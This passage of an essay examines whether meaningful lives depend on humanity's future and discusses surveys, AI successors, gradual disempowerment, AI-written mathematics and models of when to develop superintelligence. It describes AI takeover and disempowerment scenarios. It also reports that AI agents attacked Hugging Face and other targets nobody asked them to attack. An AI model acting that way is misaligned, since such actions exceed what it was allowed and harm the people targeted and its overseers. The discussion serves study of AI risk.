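|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
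| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version is the closest to *The Children of Men* because nobody dies early. Its second step is from a world in which a fifth of people can still have children to one in which nobody can. If the survival of humanity matters to people as much as Scheffler thinks, most should find that step greater than the first. Fewer than half did, and among Americans the share was not clearly higher than in the version where the catastrophe killed people.

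Scheffler could reasonably reply that people's first answers may not reflect careful thought. He says that people rely on humanity's future without noticing it, and the reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who chose the second step. Participants also judged how bad each outcome was, not whether their own work would still be worth doing. A scientist could think extinction only slightly worse than near-extinction and still lose the motivation to continue her research if she expected extinction.

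The utopia version had the largest effect, which fits Johnston's view that mere survival is not enough. However, this was also the only version in which participants read that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so some of them may have been responding to that.

Schubert and colleagues put the original question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some read a version that didn't mention a utopia. Of those who read it and ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, 86 per cent saw a bigger difference between most people dying and everyone dying than between no catastrophe and most people dying. People who work to prevent extinction may therefore be poor guides to how everyone else would answer.

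Ordinary people do not regard extinction as remote. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median estimate of its probability within about a century was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. When Americans ranked eight tasks for society, they put preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and below reducing poverty and homelessness. So the Americans surveyed do not seem to feel that a 5 per cent chance of extinction makes education and healthcare pointless.

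These surveys offer only weak evidence about how a *risk* of extinction affects people's confidence in what they do. People's estimates of the risk were not very stable. After ten or fifteen minutes' training in how to weigh probabilities against consequences, participants gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the training. A belief that changes so easily probably has little influence on daily life. Coleman and colleagues collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024, so the answers do not reflect what people have since learned about AI.

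### Reading that the end is near

No published experiment appears to have presented people with Scheffler's doomsday or infertility scenario and then measured how worthwhile they found their own activities. The closest study is a master's thesis, *An existential function of doomsday* (Kaslon, 2019). Kaslon had 202 people read an article with evidence either that the world would soon end or that bookshops would, and then asked them how meaningful their lives felt.

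Kaslon expected the approaching apocalypse to increase the sense of meaning among people who were cynical or already felt that their lives lacked meaning, which is the opposite of what Scheffler would predict. The results did not support Kaslon, but they do not support Scheffler either, because failing to find an increase does not show a decrease. Comparing the end of the world with the end of bookshops is also an awkward way to test Scheffler's claim. The end of the world would kill the readers themselves, which his scenarios carefully avoid, and the end of bookshops is a small example of the kind of cultural loss he thinks people mind.

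Other experiments measured whether people believe such news. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting humanity's end less than others did. Lifshin told PsyPost that the article should threaten non-believers more because it undermines their sense of immortality. The finding gives Scheffler some support for restricting his "we" to people who expect no life after death, but Lifshin's explanation is closer to Morgenthau's view than to Scheffler's.

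The explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cling to their culture's beliefs partly to ward off the fear of death. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, point out that effects in this field vary considerably and that some experiments had as few as 17 participants. It would be unwise to rely heavily on Lifshin's findings until other researchers have replicated them with large samples.

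### People who already expect the end

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on how beliefs about the end of the world affect responses to dangers like climate change and AI. The researchers found that the details of people's beliefs help to predict whether they want to prevent these dangers or ignore them. For example, UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures. The UCI School of Social Ecology adds that the findings challenge earlier research suggesting that people who expect the end simply care less about the future.

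Expecting the end, then, affects people in different ways. Scheffler's imaginary people are certain of the end, can do nothing about it, and mostly expect no life after death. Many real people who expect an apocalypse differ from them in at least one of these ways.

It is harder to say whether such people change their plans. Billet, one of the researchers, said that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change and to have children. If he is right, they do change their plans, and Scheffler would expect some of these changes. But a couple might decide against children for the child's sake and still find their own lives as meaningful as before. Billet made this claim while explaining why the research matters, so it needs separate evidence.

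If a survey found that people who expect extinction feel less meaning in their lives, the expectation might not be the cause. In *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (2019), a study of 141 students, Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge threatened some participants' sense of meaning. The threat made those who already felt little meaning in their lives more inclined to believe that the apocalypse was coming, but had no such effect on the others. The sample was small, but the result gives a reason to suspect that despair sometimes comes before the expectation of extinction.

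### A direct test of the conjecture

A better study would ask about particular projects. Before mentioning extinction, researchers could ask people to list things they do, including work towards a distant goal, something they make for an audience, a tradition they keep up, help they give others and a simple pleasure. People would rate how worthwhile each activity is, how much reason they have to continue it, and how much they would mind if it went badly. These ratings would match the three parts of Scheffler's prediction. *From Climate Futures to Personal Meaning* (Marczewska, Milfont and Toruj, 2026) describes a partly similar study, in which about 500 New Zealanders respond to different prompts to think about the future and the researchers look for links with meaning in life. However, the prompts ask people to imagine a future rather than the loss of one.

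The researchers would then tell each person to suppose that humanity will end a month, three centuries or three thousand years after her death, and ask her to rate the same activities again. Kauppinen's view predicts that an end three thousand years later would make almost no difference to the ratings. The researchers would also vary the cause, with some people reading about infertility that nobody caused, others about an AI system that people built and lost control of, and others about a gentle extinction, to test Johansson's suggestion about good endings. If the AI version lowered the ratings most among people who develop AI, that would suggest developers share something like Nyholm's view of their work.

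One more group should read sad news that does not affect humanity's future, such as Timmerman's story of the planet and the black hole. If ratings fell as far in this group, grief would be the likely explanation. If ratings fell only among people who read about humanity ending, and fell further for cancer research than for dinner, that would be good evidence for Scheffler's conjecture. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 400 people on each side of a comparison, so the whole study would need several thousand.

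All of these answers would still be hypothetical, and people may not act as they predict in a short survey. Researchers can't ethically convince anyone that the world is about to end, but they could follow people who already think it likely, and ask them every six months what they expect, what they are working on and how worthwhile it seems. If people lose confidence in their projects after becoming more convinced that extinction is coming, Scheffler's explanation becomes more plausible, and if they lose it before, Kaslon's does. Such a study would also show whether people recover, as Wolf expects.

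## Whether a future shaped by AI would preserve what present lives depend on

If the worth of the cancer researcher's work depends on the future, it may depend on who is alive then and what they can do, as well as on whether anyone is alive. AI systems might replace people, or people might survive but no longer direct events. People might also prosper while AI systems do the work she expected later researchers to do.

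### If AI systems replace humanity

Suppose the last humans die and AI systems continue to look after libraries, prove theorems and build telescopes. In a passage that Altshuler quotes, Scheffler defines the collective afterlife as "the continuation of human life on earth after our own deaths". By that definition, the collective afterlife would have ended. But people who want a future for their work may not need that future to be human in every sense.

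Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "we" are when philosophers discuss existential risks to us. Some of them already use the word broadly. Toby Ord's definition of humanity, for instance, includes any new kinds of moral agents that people may give rise to. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage has changed our descendants' bodies so much that biologists rightly class them as a new species, though they still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. He suspects that at least some philosophers in the debate would not call this extinction. Those philosophers then need a definition of "us" that includes such descendants but excludes dangerous AI systems.

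Sauchelli thinks the right definition depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to *animalism*, each of us is a biological organism, so no AI system without a biological body could be one of us, however wise or kind it was. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind, and we last as long as there is enough continuity in things like memory, character and consciousness. If minds need living tissue, this approach also rules out ordinary AI. But functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. If they are right, an AI system might count as one of us.

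Suppose the environment deteriorates so quickly that people can survive only by replacing almost everything except their upper brains with artificial parts. Animalism has the awkward implication that this would be extinction, even if everyone remembered their lives and carried on with them. Sauchelli expects many people who worry about existential risk to disagree, and he thinks they would do better to adopt the psychological approach. He may be right, but the example shows only that *we* might survive without our bodies. An AI system built from scratch remembers no human life, so it has a rather weak claim to be one of us under a theory based on continuity of memory.

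Whether AI systems would count as some of us may matter less than whether they could do what present work needs later people to do. That varies by activity. Cancer research is Scheffler's strongest example of work that depends on the future, and it is among the activities that AI successors could do least to save. They do not get tumours, so if they replaced humanity, a cure would be as useless as if nobody remained. Cajun cooking likewise needs people who eat. Mathematicians and novelists need readers who understand them, and they might find such readers among machines.

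Altshuler's explanation of why the afterlife matters leaves some room for non-human successors. He thinks people care about it largely because it allows a part of them to survive. They want to leave traces that express who they were, such as books or children. A tombstone expresses this better than nail clippings do. He borrows Derek Parfit's idea that survival comes in degrees. After a woman dies, she has no more experiences, but other people may remember her or have thoughts that she influenced. On this account, part of her survives through her traces only if they lead to experiences in somebody else.

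He concludes that people should care about more than the human afterlife, though he is thinking of animals, not AI. Rhinos could not remember the people who saved them, so their survival would be only a weak substitute, "the next best thing to an afterlife". An AI system might do better, since it could read a dead poet's letters and distinguish her style from other writers'. But if it has no experiences, it would preserve her only in the way a library does, by storing her letters.

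Scheffler's reasons of valuation suggest a similar condition. He fears that valuing would end with humanity, so he wants, among other things, a future with valuers in it. Valuing in his sense requires belief, reasons and feelings together. If AI successors could value things in that way, valuing would not end with us.

AI successors would probably have to be conscious to preserve what present lives depend on, and nobody knows whether digital systems can be. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible without biology. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that if extinction threatens, people should try to pass on humanity's value to artificial heirs that are at least conscious *or* rational. They even suggest that heirs without consciousness could preserve human knowledge as a gift to visitors from other planets. But if no visitors came,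 nobody would receive the gift, and the machines holding the knowledge would not care about it.

A conscious system might also care about nothing that we care about. Its writing is poor evidence of what it feels, because a system trained on human writing can produce moving sentences about Bach whether or not it feels anything. It is also unclear how much feeling Scheffler's account requires. A system that judged music worthwhile and worked hard to protect it, but would not mind at all if every orchestra stopped playing, would meet only part of his definition.

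Successors who did value things would still need some connection with our projects, which the babies in Kauppinen's Reset Event lack. AI systems that had learned from human writing would inherit far more than those babies. But they might know all our mathematics and use it only for their own purposes, since, as Sauchelli notes, great intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals. Nobody knows whether the goals people gave them would last through centuries of redesign. Engineers could try to make those goals last by building successors that were unable to want anything else. Beauvoir would have reason to object, because she thinks a project needs others who are free to take it up or refuse it.

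How the replacement happens also matters. Lavazza and Vilaça mainly have in mind a slow danger, such as a worsening climate, that gives people time to prepare their heirs. They also consider a superintelligent AI that destroys humanity, and suggest that it would be a kind of "super-successor" because people made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. This view is too generous if it implies that what the AI inherits from people makes up for killing them. Even if the AI wrote wonderful symphonies, it would have killed everyone alive, and on Nyholm's view the work of the people who built it would be at least partly anti-meaningful.

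Some people would reject even ideal successors because they are attached to humanity in particular. Sauchelli discusses Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She argues, among other things, that it may matter *to us* that the beings who go on achieving things have human bodies. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive because he thinks we should have a strong enough motivation for caring about such kinship before it guides serious choices.

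People do not usually ask for a reason of that sort before they love someone. Metz's bereaved father cannot replace his daughter with an equally good child, and a person who loves humanity need not accept a cleverer species in its place. Sauchelli's objection would therefore not defeat Scheffler's reasons of love, at least for people who have that love. But people can extend their attachments, as they do when they adopt children, and after several generations of living beside conscious AI systems they might think of those systems as family. Attachment also explains only why people would grieve at humanity's end, not why a theorem would lose its point if only machines were left to enjoy it.

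### If people survive without control

People could lose power even if no AI system seizes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these jobs, a company that insists on human staff will lose business to one that does not. When most wealth no longer comes from human work, people have less to bargain with, and their votes and purchases count for less. Each loss makes others more likely, because whoever controls the economy can also influence politics and culture.

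*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide how society uses its resources. In the absolute kind, they may struggle to meet their basic needs, which anyone would count as a lasting harm. Relative disempowerment is the harder case for theories of meaning, because people's daily comfort may give no sign that anything has gone wrong.

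Gradual disempowerment might begin before AI systems compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that unaided people will probably first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values while people still appear to be doing it. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption.

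If it did happen, most of the activities Scheffler discusses would still be worthwhile, because they require only that later people exist and can benefit from them or carry them on. There would still be patients to cure, readers for the historian's book and apprentices for the brewer. Some work would fail, such as a lifelong campaign to give ordinary people more say in government.

How much people lose also depends on which decisions remain theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale of human influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but they point out that a single number doesn't show who has the influence or which decisions people can still challenge. A society with no control over its energy supply or defence might score very low, but if it still ran its own schools and choirs, it would keep much of what individual lives depend on.

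Most people have never noticeably influenced where civilisation was going. A medieval villager didn't, and nobody thinks that this made her life meaningless. A defender of human control can reply that her descendants could still gain some influence, whereas nobody ever could if humanity were permanently disempowered. This difference is real, but it mostly affects people who were working for that influence or cared about handing it on. It does not show that the villager needed the possibility of future influence to bring up her children well.

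Kauppinen's account is less reassuring about people born later, who would need a realistic prospect of making a difference to their own successors. If AI systems would provide for every child equally well whatever the parents did, those parents would be in much the same position as the last generation he describes, even though humanity would go on. Our own lives would not lose their meaning on this account, because our successors can still benefit from what we do.

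Human history might lose more than individual lives do. Setiya hopes that people will one day be able to say that humanity sorted itself out in the end. If AI systems imposed a fair distribution of wealth that people could neither have achieved nor prevented, society might be more just, but humanity would hardly have sorted itself out. Many people would also call the permanent loss of self-government an injustice in itself. On Knutzen's view, by contrast, scientific progress would still count as long as people understood nature better, whoever governed them. Masny, who also counts art and moral effort, would find art unharmed but moral effort much reduced, because people could be kind to one another but could not reform their institutions.

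### If people prosper while AI does the work

In the third case people live well and keep the power to change course, but AI systems do most of the research. Part of mathematics may already be heading this way. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and come from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed resolution of the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s.

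Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this. OpenAI has released computer-checkable versions of many proofs, written in the programming language Lean, but it concedes that the rest may contain errors. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

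Suppose most of the proofs are correct. The model has then finished some of humanity's projects if mathematicians only wanted proofs, but if they wanted to understand why the answers are what they are, they still have a lot to study. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major results that AI produces, which would make little sense if a correct proof were all that anyone wanted.

For Knutzen, the meaning lies in future *people* coming to understand nature. An AI system that completed physics would therefore not complete the project until people had learned the physics from it. If they did, the temporary reason he gives for humanity to continue could lapse quite soon.

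Masny's analogy with Wolf leads to a different conclusion, because on Wolf's account meaning requires people to be actively engaged. A theorem that an AI system proved alone would add nothing to the meaning of human history until people did something with it. If AI systems proved every theorem first, later people would have fewer chances to add this kind of meaning, even if they knew far more than we do.

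Engagement need not mean being first, however. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter 2026) quotes Wolf's full formula, in which a person must be able to do something about the thing she loves "or with it". A mathematician can simplify someone else's proof, teach it or find a use for it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that an earlier AI result, which disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, has already inspired further work. It is less clear whether people will have a large part in such work. In June 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao expected collaborations in which people would keep the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical labour, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes. If one prompt really is enough to produce a proof, people's share may be smaller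 than Tao expected.

Some people also want the work to be their own. Van Doorn, a mathematician, recalled in Quanta Magazine that he had decided to finish certain projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI, because he wanted them "to be mine". In November 2025 he posted progress, made without AI, on a problem that Erdős had set in 1981. If an AI had produced a proof a year earlier, it would have answered the same question, but van Doorn would not have met his goal of doing the work himself.

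The cancer researcher is in a different position, because she wants patients to recover. It would be strange for her to regret a cure because a machine had found it. She might still feel like the scientist whose life's work became useless when someone else announced the result first. If her work had contributed nothing to the machine's cure, she would have no share in it, however many lives it saved. She could hope that the system had learned from her papers, though it would be very hard to tell how much they had helped.

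Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, argues that being first does not matter in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life was any worse, because what mattered was the suffering he relieved. The argument about being first is convincing, but Lederman's alien cured nobody on Earth, so people still needed Fleming's discovery. If an AI system had discovered the drug first and also treated the sick, there would have been nothing left for Fleming to do.

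Lederman accepts that such a loss would be real, since he thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself, but he denies that it would make the world worse overall. He compares it to the slow death of the dialects of Val Camonica, in the Italian Alps. It is reasonable to grieve for the dialects, but even the old people there do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. In a world without needed work, people would still have love and friendship, difficult things to attempt for their own sake, and truths worth understanding even if a machine had found them first. Lederman thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it took away one's chance to be a hero.

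He has another worry, despite his optimism. He now feels he has a small part in humanity's effort to gain knowledge, because he understands enough of what other people are doing. He fears that the work of superintelligent machines would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach. This matters for the dependence claim. An early runner in a relay can share in her team's victory because the later runners are recognisably running the same race. If AI systems took science somewhere no human could follow, it would be hard to say that they were finishing what the cancer researcher or the mathematician began.

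Scripter argues that people who lose their jobs to AI cannot find meaning elsewhere as easily as many writers suggest when they point to families, clubs or hobbies. People build meaning up over years, he says, through projects that become part of who they are, and they do so in societies that still treat a job as the mark of a respectable person. A surgeon of fifty would lose something by exchanging surgery for gardening, even if gardening is just as worthwhile. Scripter limits the claim to a transitional period, and accepts that people might live meaningful lives in a society no longer organised around paid work.

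Lederman and Scripter can therefore both be right, since a future may be better overall even if the people who live through the change lose something they cannot replace. Scripter's argument also slightly weakens Timmerman's view that most members of a last generation could make up for what they lost by taking up new projects. But many jobs give people little meaning, as Scripter agrees, and losing those jobs would be mainly a problem of income and status.

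The prosperous future also poses a difficulty for philosophers who reject the dependence claim. Of the things Wolf thinks a last generation could still do, helping one another seemed the most secure, because people would go on having needs. But if AI systems met those needs better than people could, helping would be the activity most at risk, while Frankfurt's musicians could carry on as before. People would suffer this loss while they were alive to notice it, so it would not depend on a later event damaging their lives.

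The table below compares the main positions on the three cases. It assumes that the AI successors in the first case are conscious, value things and continue some human projects. If they were not conscious, they would preserve very little more than would survive extinction.

| | AI systems replace humanity | People survive without control | People prosper while AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
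| Scheffler | Cancer research loses its point, but work for an audience may keep it | Most activities keep their point, but some political projects fail | Patients, audiences and many traditions remain |
| Knutzen | No people are left to complete science | Science still counts if people come to understand more | Science is complete once people understand it, and that reason to continue then lapses |
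| Masny, if the analogy with Wolf holds | Human history gains no more meaning unless the successors' efforts count as part of it | Art and science can add meaning, but moral effort has less scope | People have fewer chances to take an active part in science |
| Setiya | Humanity has no further chance to achieve a just society | Justice that AI systems impose is not humanity's achievement | Human life could have a meaning if people make society just |
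| Nyholm | The work that led to it is anti-meaningful if the replacement harms people | Anti-meaning depends on whether powerlessness is a serious harm | No anti-meaning, unless the work also does lasting harm |
| Wolf, Frankfurt and Timmerman | Present lives can keep most of their meaning | Present lives can keep most of their meaning | Later events take nothing away, but people may lose worthwhile work in their own lifetimes |

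## What the views imply for decisions about AI

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, people now alive would lose the rest of their lives and nobody would live after them. If the dependence claim is true, much of what people had already done would also lose some of its value. How cautious governments and AI companies ought to be when they decide how fast to develop AI depends on which of these losses they count.

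### Present lives, future lives and meaning

The simplest reason for caution is that people do not want to die. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a one per cent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a year. Masny mentions that the last generation might also suffer intensely, or despair at knowing that humanity would end with them. Someone can accept this reason without taking a view on meaning, or on whether it is good to create happy people.

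Welfare-based reasons also count everyone who might live later. Greaves considers it fairly conservative to estimate that there could be ten quadrillion of them, more than a million times the present population. But these reasons depend on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better, and anyone with the intuition of neutrality rejects that claim. Meaning-based reasons don't need it, because the cancer researcher's work may lose its point in a world without patients even if nobody has a reason to create patients.

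However, her loss does not double when the number of possible future patients doubles. Kauppinen thinks that extra generations eventually stop adding to the point of present work, and Masny says that history may need only a sufficient amount of meaning. So the strength of a meaning-based reason is probably limited by how many people's lives would lose meaning and how much each has to lose.

This matters most when money is short. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer discusses estimates by Greaves and William MacAskill of what a $100 donation can achieve. They estimate that it saves 0.025 lives, or one life for every $4,000, if spent on bednets for people in malaria zones, and adds a trillion future lives if spent on work to prevent an AI takeover. Hupfer objects that anyone who accepts such figures will favour the far future every time. No single choice like this need harm anybody, but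 a long series of them could leave people in poor countries much worse off. Hupfer thinks longtermists cannot avoid this result without giving up a basic part of their view.

Suppose instead that the donor counts only people alive today and treats every death alike. To do as much good as the bednets, $100 would have to lower the chance of extinction by about three in a trillion, and a billion dollars by three in 100,000. If extinction would also deprive each person of meaning worth half the rest of her life, the billion dollars would have to lower the chance by only two in 100,000. If the donor counts ten quadrillion future people, the billion dollars would have to lower it by only 25 in a trillion.

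If someone counts only present people, either bednets or AI safety could do more good, whether or not she also counts meaning, and she has to find out how much the safety work achieves. If she counts ten quadrillion future people, almost anything that might prevent extinction does more good than helping the poor. Adding meaning changes the total by a third, while adding future people changes it more than a millionfold. Some people will see this as a weakness of meaning-based reasons, but others will be relieved to have a reason to protect the future that does not override every other reason.

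### What a year's delay would cost

The interests of people now alive are also a reason to develop AI quickly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If advanced AI would bring cures sooner, slowing it down will lead to deaths that those cures would have prevented.

A rough calculation can compare these losses. Suppose that waiting *D* years lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δ*p*. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *L* the remaining life each would lose in the catastrophe, and *μ* the meaning each would lose as well. Let *d* be the number of deaths a year that earlier AI would prevent, and *B* what each of those people loses by dying. The wait is worth it if

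Δ*p* × *N* × (*L* + *μ*) > *D* × *d* × *B*.

Suppose that *N* is 8.2 billion, *d* is 60 million, *L* equals *B* and the wait is one year. If nobody would lose any extra meaning, the wait is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.73 percentage points. If *μ* is half of *L*, this threshold falls to 0.49 points. A two-year wait would double both thresholds.

Some of these assumptions are extreme. Roughly sixty million people die each year from all causes, so AI would have to prevent every death, including those from accidents and murder. The calculation also assumes that a slowdown would delay all of these benefits, although doctors could keep using existing AI systems. Most people who die in a given year are old and would normally lose far fewer years than the average person would lose in a catastrophe, so *L* could equal *B* only if AI made old people young again.

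Bostrom (2026) considers that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming that medicine developed by superintelligent AI could give people a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. But if *L* is 1,400 years, setting *μ* at half of *L* means that the failure of a person's projects is as bad for her as losing 700 years of life. The two assumptions are therefore implausible together. The table shows the results if the lost meaning is instead worth 20 years, half of an ordinary remaining life of 40 years.

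| Assumptions | Reduction in risk needed, ignoring meaning | Reduction needed, counting meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original illustration: *L* = *B*, *μ* = half of *L* | 0.73 points | 0.49 points |
| Rejuvenation: *L* and *B* are 1,400 years, *μ* is worth 20 years | 0.73 points | 0.72 points |
| Ordinary medicine: *L* is 40 years, *B* is 10 years, *μ* is worth 20 years | 0.18 points | 0.12 points |
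| Ordinary medicine, but AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.018 points | 0.012 points |

Meaning hardly changes the threshold if people would otherwise live for centuries. With ordinary medicine, it lowers the threshold by a third, but how much AI can improve medicine matters far more.

Philosophers would also disagree about *μ*. On Timmerman's view, it might be close to zero for most people if they had time to find new projects. On Nyholm's view, the anti-meaning falls only on people who helped to cause the catastrophe. On the attitude reading, *μ* is zero if the end comes without warning. A defender of the outcome reading could object that the formula leaves out the dead, whose unfinished work would also fail. If there were ten times as many dead people as living ones and each lost a twentieth of *L*, their losses would add as much as setting *μ* at half of *L*. But nobody can reliably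 estimate what a dead person loses.

Collective meaning gives people little reason to hurry. If Masny is right that a science completed slowly can be as meaningful as one completed quickly, a slow start does not make human history less meaningful, provided that humanity survives to do the work.

Counting ten quadrillion future people has a much larger effect, because the wait would then be worth it if it lowered the risk from AI by more than six in a billion. But this reasoning must also include the danger of extinction from other causes during the wait. Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If nuclear war and pandemics bring a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it, a year's wait has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily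 it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

### Bostrom on the best time for superintelligence

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without it.

In Bostrom's simplest case, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, and with it they have 1,400 if they survive the launch. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This is only the break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

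Bostrom allows years before and after the launch to differ in quality, and meaning could be part of that difference. But quality hardly affects the answer when one option offers 35 times as many years. If AI did so much of the worthwhile work that a year of life after the launch was worth only half as much as a year now, the break-even risk would still be 94 per cent. For the break-even risk to fall to 50 per cent, a later year would have to be worth about a seventeenth of a present one.

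A more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch, and at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk from launching starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

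or immediately if this is not above zero. The table gives the waits that follow from the formula.

| Initial risk | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

It makes sense to wait longest when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, people soon have a fairly safe system, and if it is very slow, too many of them die waiting for a small improvement.

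Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate, which makes short waits look worse than they are. If one person in forty died each year, about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people die in old age, so fewer deaths come in the first few years and more come later. To justify a one-year wait when the risk is low, the wait has to cut the risk by about 2.4 percentage points in Bostrom's model, but only about 0.7 with the real death rate. An initial risk of 20 per cent that fell by a tenth each year would then justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

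In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after researchers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best launch date also differs between people, because the old, the ill and the very poor have less to lose from an early launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date.

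None of these sums includes a loss like *μ*. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he was examining one part of a more complex view and would not endorse that part as the whole truth. As Scheffler would expect, some people who consider only the interests of the living count humanity's survival among those interests.

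In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper "AI accelerationism" and considers it abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy, and someone who puts the initial risk as high as 50 per cent can use Bostrom's formula to argue for waiting nine years. But Bostrom's advice to move quickly now and pause later is dangerous if competitive pressure would keep companies from pausing.

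### What the 2026 proposals appeal to

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They also hoped for a much better future with AI, but did not mention the meaning of present lives or of human history. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

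In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. He says he was convinced because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to make their systems safer. He weighs these safety concerns against AI's benefits for health, prosperity and freedom. He ends by saying that "we owe it to humanity to try", as Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. That line fits a concern for people's lives just as well as it fits Scheffler's love of humanity. It would be wrong to attribute a meaning-based argument to Amodei or to the employees who signed the July statement.

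Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* treated the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

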